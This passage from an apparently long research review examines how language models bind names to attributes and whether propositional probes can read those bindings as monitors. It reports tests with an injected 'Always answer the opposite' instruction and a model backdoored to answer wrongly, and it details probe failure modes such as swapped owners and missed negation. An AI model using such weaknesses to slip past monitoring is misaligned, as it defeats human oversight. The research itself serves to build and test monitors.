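Exchanging both sets restores the original pairing, and accuracy recovers. This is good evidence by Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, because changing the stored pairing changed the answer.

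Models seem to use the same tags for many kinds of fact. In a version of the task with three people, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the binding vectors with ones estimated from either the same task or other tasks. Vectors from the same task gave 88% accuracy, compared with 80% for vectors from sentences about favourite foods, 71% for those from coloured shapes, and only 47% for those from short biographies. The edits worked better in larger models.

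Binding IDs also handle Jackendoff's problem of 2, which is how to represent two instances of the same thing at once, at least in simple cases. If Carol from Italy likes arts and Carol from Japan likes hunting, a tag for the word "Carol" couldn't distinguish them. The experimenters found that each statement has its own tag, shared by the name, the country and the hobby. Swapping the tags between the two Carols swapped their hobbies almost every time.

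The information a probe needs can span several tokens, which complicates building one. A name's binding information appears both at the name and at the token after it. When the attribute was a whole biography, replacing the activation at its first token did not replace the attribute, because the information covers many tokens. The attribute "plans to deceive the user" is also several tokens long, so a probe that reads only one of them could miss part of it.

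Language models don't always use binding IDs either. Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, had to classify film reviews using options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". Feng and Steinhardt ran a second prompt with the two letters swapped, and copied into the original run only the activations for the end of "Negative" or "Positive" and the space after it. This was almost enough to make the model use the new letters. If the model had relied on binding IDs, the change should have had no effect, because the words and their order were the same in both prompts. The model had apparently stored the letter together with the option's text, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*. A probe that looks for matching tags would not detect this kind of binding.

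Where the model does use tags, they come from a continuous space. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the binding vectors that tag two pairs, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new vectors made by mixing known ones. The model could distinguish the pairs again when the new vectors were far apart, but it answered correctly only about half the time when they were close together. This resembles Smolensky's prediction about overlapping roles, except that here the tags overlap.

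### Order as the index

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) report that position in this continuous space mostly reflects the order in which entities are mentioned. They gave Llama2-7B passages that put seven objects in seven lettered boxes, followed by a question about one box. They collected the activations at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, one direction sorted the boxes by order of mention. They call a box's place in this order its *ordering ID*.

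Moving an activation along this direction changed the answer. In one passage Box Z held the coffee, and the other boxes held, in order, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat. Asked about Box Z, the model gave these answers as the experimenters added more steps:

| Steps added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

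The model output "map" twice and never output "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each ordering ID covers a range of values, so steps of a fixed size can land in the same range twice or skip one. The errors are what the pointer scheme predicts for a wrong address. The model outputs the object from a different box, rather than a blend of objects such as coffee and stone.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction encoded order or just the number of preceding tokens. They added filler such as "I see that" to the start of the passage, which moves every box later without changing the order. Values along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the amount of filler.

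However, words can match in order without being bound. Dai and colleagues rewrote the passages so that the objects and boxes came in the same order but no object was in a box. For example, there was an apple, and somewhere else there was Box E. The correlation between an object's value and the matching box's value fell only slightly. So a probe that joins words with matching order would report that the apple is in Box E, although the passage doesn't say so. This prediction follows from their result, but they did not test such a probe as a monitor.

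The experiment used activations from the question, so it doesn't show how the model encodes order in the passage itself. This matters because a monitor may need to read a passage that nobody has asked a question about.

### A grid of entities and relations

A single ordering number is also not enough when each entity has several attributes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, therefore used short stories with three entities and four relations, such as this one about where three men were born, live, and so on (with the third man left out):

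| | 1: born in | 2: lives in | 3: loves | 4: dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| 2: Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |

They found that a model's activation at "Berlin" encodes the word's cell (entity 2, relation 2) in this grid. The numbers follow the order in which the text introduced the entities and relations. They call the arrangement a *cell-based binding representation*.

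They recovered the grid from Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B using *partial least squares*, which works roughly as follows:

1. For every attribute in the stories, record the activation at a middle layer (4,096 numbers) and its label, which is the pair of entity and relation numbers.
2. Stack the activations in a matrix H and the labels in a matrix Y. Find the unit vectors **w** and **c** that maximise the covariance between H**w** and Y**c**. The vector **w** is then the direction in activation space that varies most closely with the labels.
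3. Remove the part of the data that this direction accounts for, and repeat to find further directions.
4. Predict the labels from an activation's coordinates along these directions, using ordinary linear regression.

Principal component analysis would pick the directions of greatest variation whether or not they related to the labels. With partial least squares, two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. The fit was almost as good when the experimenters relabelled 1, 2, 3, 4 as 1, 3, 9, 27, so the activations seem to preserve the order of the cells rather than exact numbers.

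A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the grid, so Dai and colleagues (2026) edited it. If W is the matrix that turns an activation **h** into grid coordinates, the edit

**h**\* = **h** + αW<sup>T</sup>(**p** − W**h**)

moves the activation toward a chosen point **p** and leaves its other directions alone. Using 10,000 target points, they moved attributes around the grid and measured how strongly the model favoured each attribute as the answer. The score peaked near the attribute's own cell and fell off smoothly with distance. Adding noise-like perturbations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while perturbations along random directions had little effect.

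Their questions gave an example instead of naming the relation. If Sean lives in Perm, the prompt pairs Sean with Perm and then asks what goes with Jose. To answer, the model must get the relation from "Perm" and the entity from "Jose". Shifting the relation number at "Perm" made the model favour Jose's attribute under the next relation, and shifting the entity number at "Jose" made it favour the next person's attribute. Shifting either number at the final token had similar effects, so the final token apparently holds the answer's entity and relation numbers before the model retrieves the answer.

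The grid stayed largely the same when the experimenters shuffled or deleted some of the later attributes. A decoder trained on one version still predicted the cells in the other with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The grid reflected meaning as well as order, since relations with similar meanings, such as working as an editor and serving as one, had similar coordinates. This suggests that a probe would confuse similar relations more often than dissimilar ones, although the experiment didn't measure such errors.

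A bigger problem for monitoring is that the grid's position shifts between subjects. A decoder trained on stories about cities did less well on some other subjects, such as jobs, probably because its directions overlap with directions that encode the subject. If this overlap added 1 to the relation number in stories about jobs, the decoder would assign every job to the relation after the correct one. It would misread a man's current job as his dream job, even though the model had represented the facts correctly.

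Dai and colleagues (2026) corrected for the shift by adding the average difference between activations in the two subjects, and the fit improved. But their formula computes a separate correction for each cell, so choosing the right correction requires knowing the attribute's cell, which is what a monitor is meant to identify. They acknowledge that the corrections may contain information about the cells, since for some pairs of subjects the correction alone predicted the cells better than the uncorrected activation did. A single correction for the whole subject would avoid this problem, and they assume one in their theoretical explanation, but the improved fit came from separate corrections and doesn't show how well a single one would work.

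The researchers also tested the decoder on real documents from Re-DocRED, a standard dataset for extracting relations from text. It did better on documents that resembled its training examples. They did not examine how the model assigns numbers when an entity in one sentence becomes an attribute in another. For example, a text might first say that the model deceived the user and later that the user was deceived by the model. A coherent monitor should return the same proposition both times, but the proposition might end up in different cells.

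### How binding emerges in training

A network could do well on some binding tasks without binding anything. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a transformer through training to see when it stopped relying on such shortcuts. Its task was to read a program and give the value of one variable. A small example would be:

```
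a = 5
c = 7
b = a
d = c
value of d?
```

The answer is 7, because *d* points to *c* and *c* is 7. The experiment used chains up to four steps deep and included irrelevant chains, like the one from *b* to *a* here, as distractors.

Wu and colleagues found that the network learned in three phases. At first it gave numbers at random. It then learned a shallow rule that favoured variables assigned early in the program. In the example above, such a rule would give 5, which is a swap error, but it would be right whenever the question concerned an early assignment. In the third phase, the network developed a systematic mechanism that tracked bindings from layer to layer and followed the chains accurately, even though its architecture had no built-in memory for variables.

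The network learned only from programs like these, so language models may not go through the same phases. But the result shows that correct answers are weak evidence of binding when a shortcut would often produce them. Similarly, a belief monitor might look accurate just by labeling the first person mentioned as the deceiver, if that is usually true in the test passages.

What a network stores also depends on what its task requires. McCoy and colleagues trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, and found that the networks encoded both the letters and their positions. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which made their original order irrelevant, a code without positions described the networks' activations well. Language models perform a much wider range of tasks, and predicting text often requires knowing who did what to whom. Still, a probe could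 fail to find some pairing because predicting the text didn't require it.

### Do the old limits apply?

The older literature is mostly about systems that have to store several facts in one vector. A transformer keeps a separate activation for each token, so its storage grows with the length of the passage, and the facts don't have to fit into a fixed number of slots.

Separate storage is also what allows a model to bind by addition, which failed for the red square and the blue circle. Take the four tagged activations for Alice, Laos, Bob and Peru and add them up:

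Alice + Laos + Bob + Peru + **b**<sub>E</sub>(0) + **b**<sub>A</sub>(0) + **b**<sub>E</sub>(1) + **b**<sub>A</sub>(1).

If a model binds purely by adding a tag to each word's activation, the activations for "Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru" have the same total as they would with the countries swapped. The tags show who lives where only while each stays with its word. A probe that averages activations over a passage should therefore lose the pairing completely, even though the model still has it. This prediction follows from the equation for binding IDs, and none of the experiments described here tested it on a probe.

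Crowding can still occur in the tags. A model with plenty of room for words still needs tags that it can tell apart, and the experiments above found confusion between nearby ones. If the tags lie in order along a line, confusion should mostly involve neighbours. Attention compares vectors by their dot product, which on a single line would just favour the largest number. With one more dimension, it can pick the nearest. If the stored tag for ID *k* is (2*k*, −*k*²) and the query for ID *x* is (*x*, 1), their dot product is

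2*xk* − *k*² = *x*² − (*x* − *k*)²,

which is highest when *k* = *x*. For *x* = 2, the IDs 1, 2, 3 and 4 score 3, 4, 3 and 0. The neighbours are close competitors and the fourth ID isn't. Nobody has shown that models use this particular formula, but any comparison based on distance would have the same effect.

When Dai and colleagues (2026) plotted the grid in two dimensions, some cells disappeared for some subjects, and the scores for different attributes overlapped heavily. They attribute this to plotting only two dimensions and suggest that the cells separate in further ones. The model may be able to use those dimensions, but a probe restricted to the two most informative directions would merge some facts.

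The other place for crowding is the final token, where the model assembles its answer. Attention delivers a weighted sum of what it finds, so some of the wrong attribute gets in. But the weights depend exponentially on the match, and this makes a large difference. In the earlier tensor product example, the roles "deceiver" and "deceived" had a dot product of 0.6, and a query for the deceiver returned the model plus 0.6 of the user. Suppose that attention compares the same two vectors and multiplies the results by 10, giving scores of 10 and 6. The wrong filler's share is then

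e<sup>6</sup> / (e<sup>10</sup> + e<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 0.018,

or about 2%. If the dot product were 0.95 instead, the share would be about 38%. The model would go from almost no interference to a great deal over a fairly narrow range of overlap, whereas Smolensky's crosstalk grows in proportion. A probe that compares tags less sharply than the model does could therefore make swap errors on passages that the model itself reads correctly.

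All this assumes a question with one answer. The answer to "Who is deceiving whom?" has several fillers, but the model can retrieve each one when it needs to write it. It may therefore never put the whole proposition together in one place, in which case a monitor could not read it from a single activation.

### The case for implicit tensor products

Some evidence suggests that a single activation can hold most of a sentence, including who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues trained a small transformer to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its full stop. It made no errors on sentences like "The spy helped the poet" with any of the seven language models they tested. In most cases, it also reconstructed more than half of the complex sentences word for word.

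They then applied their tensor product equation to GPT-OSS-20b as it worked on arithmetic, logic, Python code and grammar. One task defined two functions and two lists, *x* and *y*, and asked for the result of applying one function to one list. When they replaced the activations for the varying part of the input, at every layer, with the equation's output, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. They also edited the model's own activations by subtracting the equation's term for one word-role pair and adding its term for another. When such an edit made the function apply to the other list, the model gave the matching answer 96% of the time. The average across 31 kinds of edit was 90%.

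The equation worked best under the assumption that each token stores itself and all the tokens before it, each paired with a role. If each token stored only its own word and role, the simpler assumption should have worked just as well. Editing a word's own activation was usually enough to replace it with another word, but moving a word to a different role succeeded substantially less often unless the experimenters also edited other tokens. A probe that reads only the activation at "user" may therefore identify the user reliably but miss part of the evidence about whether the user is the deceiver or the deceived.

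The weak point in this case is that the equation is very flexible. It can imitate plain addition as well as the compressed products described in the previous section. If every filler and role vector has an extra entry that is always 1, so that a filler is (f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>, 1) and a role is (r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, 1), the grid of products includes f<sub>1</sub> × 1, f<sub>2</sub> × 1, 1 × r<sub>1</sub> and 1 × r<sub>2</sub>. A matrix W that keeps only these entries can return **f** + **r**, a word vector plus a binding vector. So where a token holds one pair, a good fit can't distinguish a tensor product from a binding ID.

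Adding words and tags together would lose track of which word goes with which tag when a token holds several pairs, but the reconstructions from full stops kept the pairing. As the previous section described, the equation also worked for word-role pairs missing from its training data, which is evidence against a separate feature for each pair. Something like multiplication is therefore the best explanation of how full stops store these pairs. It is less clear whether the models use this stored information, because a separate network did the reconstructing.

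In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) argues that transformers approximate a vector symbolic architecture. Attention compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, and uses the result to weight that token's *value*. Dhayalkar treats the keys as roles, the values as fillers, the comparison as unbinding, and the residual stream as the sum in which a vector symbolic system stores its bindings. On this view, unbinding works well if the keys are nearly orthogonal and attention concentrates on few tokens. Otherwise, bindings interfere with one another. The argument is a synthesis of existing work, not an experiment. The analogy is loose because a transformer can keep a key and a value in separate vectors without multiplying them together.

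If either this argument or McCoy and colleagues' is right, training has supplied the flexible binding that Greff and colleagues thought neural networks lacked.

### The case for positions and pointers

The same attention mechanism also fits the description of a pointer. The key is an address, the value is the content stored there, and the query points to it. The experiments on ordering IDs and the grid support this reading because small changes to the coordinates led the model to a different, intact answer. If the final token had held a blend of all the attributes, shifting its coordinates would more likely have changed the proportions of the blend.

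Each address is something like "the second entity introduced" rather than a token position, as the tests with filler and exchanged positions show. This account is incomplete, since *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that models combine this positional retrieval with lexical and reflexive kinds, and the multiple-choice task had no separate address. The grid also put relations with similar meanings close together, whereas a computer's addresses are unrelated to what is stored there.

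The two views are closer than their names suggest, because both use order as the main index. At the full stops of complex sentences, McCoy and colleagues got the best fit from roles like "third from the left and second from the right", which beat grammatical roles such as subject and object. The views differ on whether the model multiplies the index with the word and stores many such products together, or attaches the index to the word and looks it up later. The evidence favours lookup for simple questions about entities and attributes, and products for tokens that summarise a sentence, and a model could easily use both.

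The old predictions for a monitor depend on which activation it reads, so the table separates the two cases. Every entry about probes is an inference, because none of the experiments in the last column tested whether probes fail as predicted. They tested the models' answers or fitted equations to the models' activations.

| Prediction from the older literature | If one activation holds several products | If each word has a tag and the model looks it up | Evidence from language models |
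|---|---|---|---|
| The network cannot store a pairing that has no dedicated unit (stated by Cer and O'Reilly) | Does not apply | Does not apply | The fitted equation handled most withheld word-role pairs |
| Two facts with the same roles become interchangeable (stated by Smolensky) | Survives, unless the roles also identify the fact | Applies only if a probe averages over tokens | Exchanging tags exchanged the facts about two Carols |
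| Wrong fillers intrude in proportion to the overlap between roles (stated by Smolensky) | Survives for a probe that queries with the role vector | Becomes a sharp threshold for the model | Accuracy fell to about half when two tags were close together |
| Clean-up may return something absent from the passage (derived from vector symbolic architectures) | Survives if the products are compressed | Does not apply, since the content stays at its own token | No direct test in these experiments |
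| A wrong address returns another filler, complete and without blur (derived from pointers) | Not expected | Survives | Moving the ordering ID by one step changed "coffee" to "stone" |
| Items beyond the number of slots are lost (stated by Smolensky) | Replaced by growing interference | Does not apply to storage, though tags may crowd | No direct test in these experiments |

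## How does a probe read bindings?

A binding probe has to detect which people, places and other concepts a passage mentions and which of them belong together. Older probes got the pairing from the layout of the text. For example, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) decoded the contents of beakers in a simulated chemistry task. Every text began by listing the beakers in order, with eight tokens for each, so the experimenters knew in advance which activations went with which beaker.

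A monitor usually won't have that advantage. Propositional probes, which Feng and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, look for the pairing in the model's activations. They are a small step toward what David Chalmers calls *thought logging*. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers imagines a system that keeps an up-to-date record of as many of an AI's beliefs and other attitudes toward propositions as possible.

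Feng and colleagues worked with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each passage gave the country, favourite food and occupation of two people, so the probe had six propositions to recover. The passages drew on 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. The simplest ones followed a fixed template, with sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy". GPT-3.5-turbo then rewrote these as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish.

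### Detecting the words

Each list has its own *domain probe*. To build the one for countries, Feng and colleagues averaged the activations for each country in the template passages, then subtracted the average over all countries. This leaves one vector **u**<sub>i</sub> for each country *i*. Given a new activation **Z**, the probe computes the dot product **u**<sub>i</sub> · **Z** for every country and outputs the country with the highest one. If all the dot products are below a threshold, the probe classifies the token as not naming a country.

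The probe runs at every token, using layer 20 of the model's 40. The choice of layer came from gradient-based estimates of how much each activation contributes to the model's answer. Most of the information about a country was at the country's own token, in the middle layers. Foods took two tokens each, and the second carried the information.

The probe doesn't detect relations at all. It infers them from the lists: a country always means LivesIn, and a food always means LikesToEat.

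The paper's appendices give two accounts of how the researchers chose the thresholds. In one, they used held-out template passages, and in the other, held-out stories and translations. If the second account is right, the probes were fitted in small part to the harder texts, so "trained only on templates" is slightly too strong.

### Finding the directions that carry binding

The next step is to find the binding subspace. The binding-ID experiments had already estimated Δ, the difference between the binding vectors of the first and second pair. Feng and colleagues used it to erase the binding, and then searched for every direction that would put the binding back:

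1. Take a passage such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." Add half of Δ to John's activation and subtract half from Mary's. Both binding vectors are now at the midpoint, ½(**b**(0) + **b**(1)), so they no longer distinguish the two people. Do the same for the countries.
2. Add a small vector **x** to John's activation and subtract it from Mary's. Add a small vector **y** to Spain's and subtract it from Singapore's.
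3. Ask where each person lives, and average the probabilities that the model gives to the two correct answers. This average is the *binding strength* F(**x**, **y**).
4. Find how F responds to each combination of an entry of **x** and an entry of **y**. These second derivatives, ∂²F/∂x<sub>p</sub>∂y<sub>q</sub>, form a matrix H. Feng and colleagues call it the Hessian.

With no added vectors, the model can only guess between the two countries, so F(0, 0) = 0.5. Changing the names alone shouldn't help, because the countries would still be indistinguishable, and changing the countries alone shouldn't help either. Only the combination matters, which is why the method needs second derivatives. For small changes,

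F(**x**, **y**) ≈ 0.5 + **x**<sup>T</sup>H**y**.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and only the first carried binding information. H might have 0.3 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. With **x** = (1, 0) and **y** = (1, 0), F is 0.8, so the model mostly pairs John with Spain. If **y** is (−1, 0) instead, F is 0.2, and the model mostly pairs John with Singapore. With **x** = (0, 1), F is 0.5 for any **y**.

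In the real model, H has 5,120 rows and columns, and binding can involve any mixture of them. *Singular value decomposition* sorts this out. It finds pairs of directions, **u**<sub>k</sub> for names and **v**<sub>k</sub> for attributes, each with a strength s<sub>k</sub>, such that

**x**<sup>T</sup>H**y** = Σ<sub>k</sub> s<sub>k</sub> (**x** · **u**<sub>k</sub>)(**y** · **v**<sub>k</sub>).

These **u**<sub>k</sub> are unrelated to the country vectors above. The researchers kept the 50 strongest pairs. Computing H using 20 passages took about five hours on a small cluster.

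The *binding similarity* of two activations is then

d(**Z**<sub>s</sub>, **Z**<sub>t</sub>) = Σ<sub>k</sub> s<sub>k</sub>² (**u**<sub>k</sub> · **Z**<sub>s</sub>)(**u**<sub>k</sub> · **Z**<sub>t</sub>).

This formula uses the name directions **u**<sub>k</sub> for both words, which is odd because H pairs them with separate directions for attributes. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that a name and its country have the same binding vector at around layer 15, where the model reads the name's vector. They suggest that the country's vector then changes before the model reads it at around layer 30. They therefore compare both words at layer 15, but admit that the real justification for this choice is the probe's performance.

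Researchers have built similar probes for vision models. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) also splits activations into a feature part and a binding part, and uses a dot product between projected activations to decide whether two image patches belong to the same object. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), a probe that only multiplies pairs of activation entries recovered nearly as much binding information from the vision model DINOv2 as a four-layer network did. This is some evidence that such a simple formula doesn't miss much, at least for images.

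### Joining the words

In the last step, the probe collects every token where it detected a name. Then, for each token where it detected an attribute, it picks the name with the highest binding similarity and outputs the pair.

Take "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." with these invented scores:

| | Laos | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8 | 3 |
| Bob | 2 | 7 |

Laos goes to Alice (8 beats 2) and Peru goes to Bob (7 beats 3). The output is LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

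Now suppose the passage is "Alice and Bob are friends. The latter lives in Peru. The former lives in Laos." The countries come in the opposite order to the names, and the scores might be less clear:

| | Laos | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 |
| Bob | 6 | 7 |

The probe picks the highest-scoring name for each country separately, so it assigns Bob to both. If it had to assign each person a different country, it would compare the total scores of the two possible assignments. The correct assignment scores 5 + 7 = 12 and the swapped one scores 6 + 3 = 9, so the probe would choose the correct one.

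Feng and colleagues saw something like this when they tested this order of names and countries. The probe got both countries right in only 44% of passages. Guessing each country independently would give 25%, and pairing by order alone would give 0%. In 78% of the failures, the probe gave both countries to the same person. Requiring it to give them to different people raised accuracy to 76%.

The probe handled the other four orders well, including "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively". Putting a long description between a name and its country made no difference. So the metric seems to read both real binding and order of mention, as we would expect if the model's tags mostly record order.

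Some of the probe's errors may come from the model. Given "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", Tulu tended to give Alice as both the first and the second name in the text. The probe did about as well on this sentence as on the former-and-latter version. It's hard to tell how many of its errors are misreadings and how many are accurate readings of the model's own mistakes.

### How well did it work?

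The researchers compared the probe with the model's own answers to questions such as "What is the occupation of John?". They measured the fraction of passages with all six propositions right and the *Jaccard index*, the number of propositions in both the probe's output and the correct set divided by the number in either. If the probe assigns Laos to Bob instead of Alice and gets everything else right, five propositions are in both sets and seven are in either, for a score of 0.71.

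| Test | Probe, all six right | Probe, Jaccard | Answers, all six right | Answers, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates, injected instruction | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Stories, injected instruction | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish, injected instruction | 24% | 0.76 | 6% | 0.51 |
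| Spanish, backdoored model | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

Many of the full probe's errors on stories and in Spanish came from the domain probes, which detect the words, rather than from binding. The domain probes found exactly the right names in 99% of stories, but the right countries in 92%, occupations in 88% and foods in only 85%. If these errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of stories, which would be the most the full probe could achieve. It achieved 55%. In Spanish, the corresponding figures were 35% and 26%, and the domain probes did worst on foods, at 58%. Better word detectors might therefore improve the full probe more than a better binding metric would, at least when the text describes two people.

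The injected instruction, "Always answer the opposite," ruined the model's answers but had almost no effect on the probe. It came before the passage, so it could have changed the activations that the probe reads. If it had come after, the test would have been uninformative, because tokens can't attend to later tokens and the passage's activations would have been the same with or without the instruction.

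For the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish passages wrongly. The model then got none right, while the probe still achieved a Jaccard index of 0.68, down from 0.78. The share of passages for which the probe got all six propositions right fell from 26% to 9%. The fine-tuning could have damaged the model's bindings or just moved them away from where the probe reads.

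The gender test used 400 passages that stated the gender and occupation of two people. The probe checked whether an occupation's token was more similar to "male" or "female". It was much less biased than the model's answers, though it still did worse when the facts went against stereotype. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model binds and how it answers. Bias in binding would be misbinding, and a probe that read the model accurately would report the wrong binding. None of these tests involved a model that deceived anyone on its own initiative.

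The researchers also repeated their main experiments on Llama-2-13b-chat and got mostly similar results. No one seems to have published a replication of the complete method on a newer model, although later work tests parts of it.

### Swapping is easier than reading

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) is a more common way to find a subspace like this. It uses gradient descent to find directions along which swapping two people's activations also swaps their countries in the model's answers. When Feng and colleagues replaced their Hessian metric with a dot product in a DAS subspace, the probe got all six propositions right in 0% of templates and at most 1% of stories. On the templates, its Jaccard index was 0.35 with a 50-dimensional DAS subspace and 0.33 with either a one-dimensional DAS subspace or a random subspace.

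That number is probably not the result of guessing. Independent guesses about who owns each attribute would average 0.36, and would get all six right about 1.6% of the time. A probe that always gives both countries to one person, both foods to one person and both jobs to one person gets three right and three wrong, for 3/9 = 0.33. The failed probes more likely scored one name higher in every comparison, which happens with dot products if one activation is larger than the other along the relevant directions.

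This makes the result weaker evidence against DAS than it looks. DAS found directions that swapped the first two people. But its training rewards successful swaps, and nothing in that training makes the dot product a good measure of which attribute belongs to which person. The Hessian, by contrast, measures how names and attributes match.

The Hessian metric has a similar problem with three people. In passages about three people and three countries, the researchers swapped the activations of each pair of people within the 50-dimensional subspace, and the model's answers swapped accordingly for every pair. DAS failed to swap the second person with the third. So the Hessian subspace encodes the difference between the second and third person, and the model uses that difference, even though H came only from passages about two people.

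The metric still didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, and Feng and colleagues concede that their methods may be "too noisy for contexts with more than two entities". Every score in the table above comes from passages about two people, and the evidence for the probe, unlike the evidence for the subspace, doesn't extend to three. This is a severe limit because the business emails or agent logs a monitor reads would often involve a dozen people.

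They suggest that some of the 50 directions may have nothing to do with binding. Swapping along such a direction doesn't affect the output because the model doesn't use it, but the direction still counts toward the score. They also mention that the subspace might be incomplete.

Another possible cause is the form of the metric. Suppose the tags lie on a line, with the first person and country at −1, the second at 1 and the third at 1.5. The second country's dot products with the three people are −1, 1 and 1.5, so the probe wrongly matches it to the third person. It also matches the third country to the third person, with a dot product of 2.25. If the model picks the *nearest* tag, it will answer correctly, and swapping the tags will swap its answers. With only two people, at −1 and 1, the sign of the dot product is enough to match each country correctly. A metric based on distance would avoid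 this error, but Feng and colleagues did not test one.

A probe could also take its directions from attention, where the model does its own matching. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares how queries and keys vary together when the key belongs to the right box with how they do when it belongs to a wrong one. The difference isolates directions for order of mention and entity identity. Intervening on the keys in these subspaces changed which box the model chose, while intervening in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. A propositional probe built on these directions wouldn't need to assume that names and attributes share one set of binding vectors. Dai and colleagues' grid of entities and relations is an alternative that can hold more facts but shifts between subjects.

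### What the lookup cannot express

The lookup returns exactly one name for each attribute it detects, however high or low the scores are, so it makes some errors that no improvement in the metric would fix. The examples below follow from this rule and assume that the domain probes work perfectly. The experiments did not test these examples.

| Passage | What the lookup returns |
|---|---|
| "Alice and Bob both live in Laos." | Laos for Alice or for Bob, but not both |
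| "Alice does not live in Laos." | LivesIn(Alice, Laos) |
| "Alice lives in Laos. The conference is in Peru." | LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Alice, Peru) |
| "Alice lives in Laos. Fatima lives in Peru.", with Fatima missing from the list of names | LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Alice, Peru) |
| "Alice was born in Peru and lives in Laos." | LivesIn(Alice, Peru) and LivesIn(Alice, Laos) |

If a passage says "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Laos." there are two tokens for Laos, and the probe can match each to its own owner. But if the passage mentions the shared country only once, as in "Alice and Bob live in Laos," one token has two owners. The test passages never gave two people the same country, so the published scores don't reflect this problem.

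A cutoff would help, because the probe could then return every name that scores above it, allowing an attribute to have two owners or none. The cutoff would have to be set separately for each model, since scores run into the hundreds for Tulu and above ten thousand for Llama-2-13b-chat. The rule that each person must have a different country, which fixed many of the errors above, would prevent the probe from reporting shared attributes.

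The Fatima case seems the most worrying for monitoring. When an attribute's real owner is missing from the list, the probe assigns the attribute to someone else, and nothing in the output indicates a problem. If the attribute were "plans to deceive the user", the monitor would flag the wrong party.

Negation is difficult for a different reason, which is that the probe cannot output "not". In "Alice does not live in Laos", the activations may well give "Alice" and "Laos" a high binding similarity, because the sentence does relate them. Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes also failed on negation, although they could output "false".

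The output doesn't record roles either. In "the model deceives the user", both the model and the user belong with "deceives", and a similarity score only measures how strongly each is bound to it. Propositional probes as built therefore can't distinguish this sentence from "the user deceives the model". Feng and colleagues list binding roles to fillers as a task for future probes, citing Smolensky's tensor products.

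### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A probe with enough capacity can learn to give right answers from activations that don't really contain them in any useful form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They define

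selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe trained on activations from the language model ELMo identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a small neural network did so with 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe got 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's two accuracies, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network, so the neural network's high score on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

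Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that link each word to its grammatical parent, which is closer to reading bindings. The control version picked a rule at random for each word, linking every occurrence of it to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of activations much as the binding metric does, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, so even a simple formula can memorise a great deal. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that we can't tell whether the probe relied on spurious features.

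Memorising words is harmless for domain probes, since "Laos" always means Laos. It would be a problem for a probe that detects a concept like deception, because a text can describe deception without using the word "deception".

Binding needs a different control. The passages pair names and countries at random, so a probe can't memorise the pairs, but it can match them by order. In the templates, the first person's country always comes first, and the same is true of foods and jobs. A probe that ignored binding and matched by order would get every template right, and the 97% in the table doesn't rule this out. The former-and-latter passages are a better test because matching by order would score zero on them.

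*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem more generally, by shuffling the correct labels only among activations from the same position. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can still exploit position but nothing else. A control for a binding probe could shuffle labels only among entities with the same place in the order of mention. Feng and colleagues did not run such a control, though they reversed two sentences in half of the gender passages to keep the probe from relying on order.

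### Decodable but unused

Even a highly selective probe may read information that the model does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' tokens, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. Patching did change the answer in the middle layers, where probes could read little.

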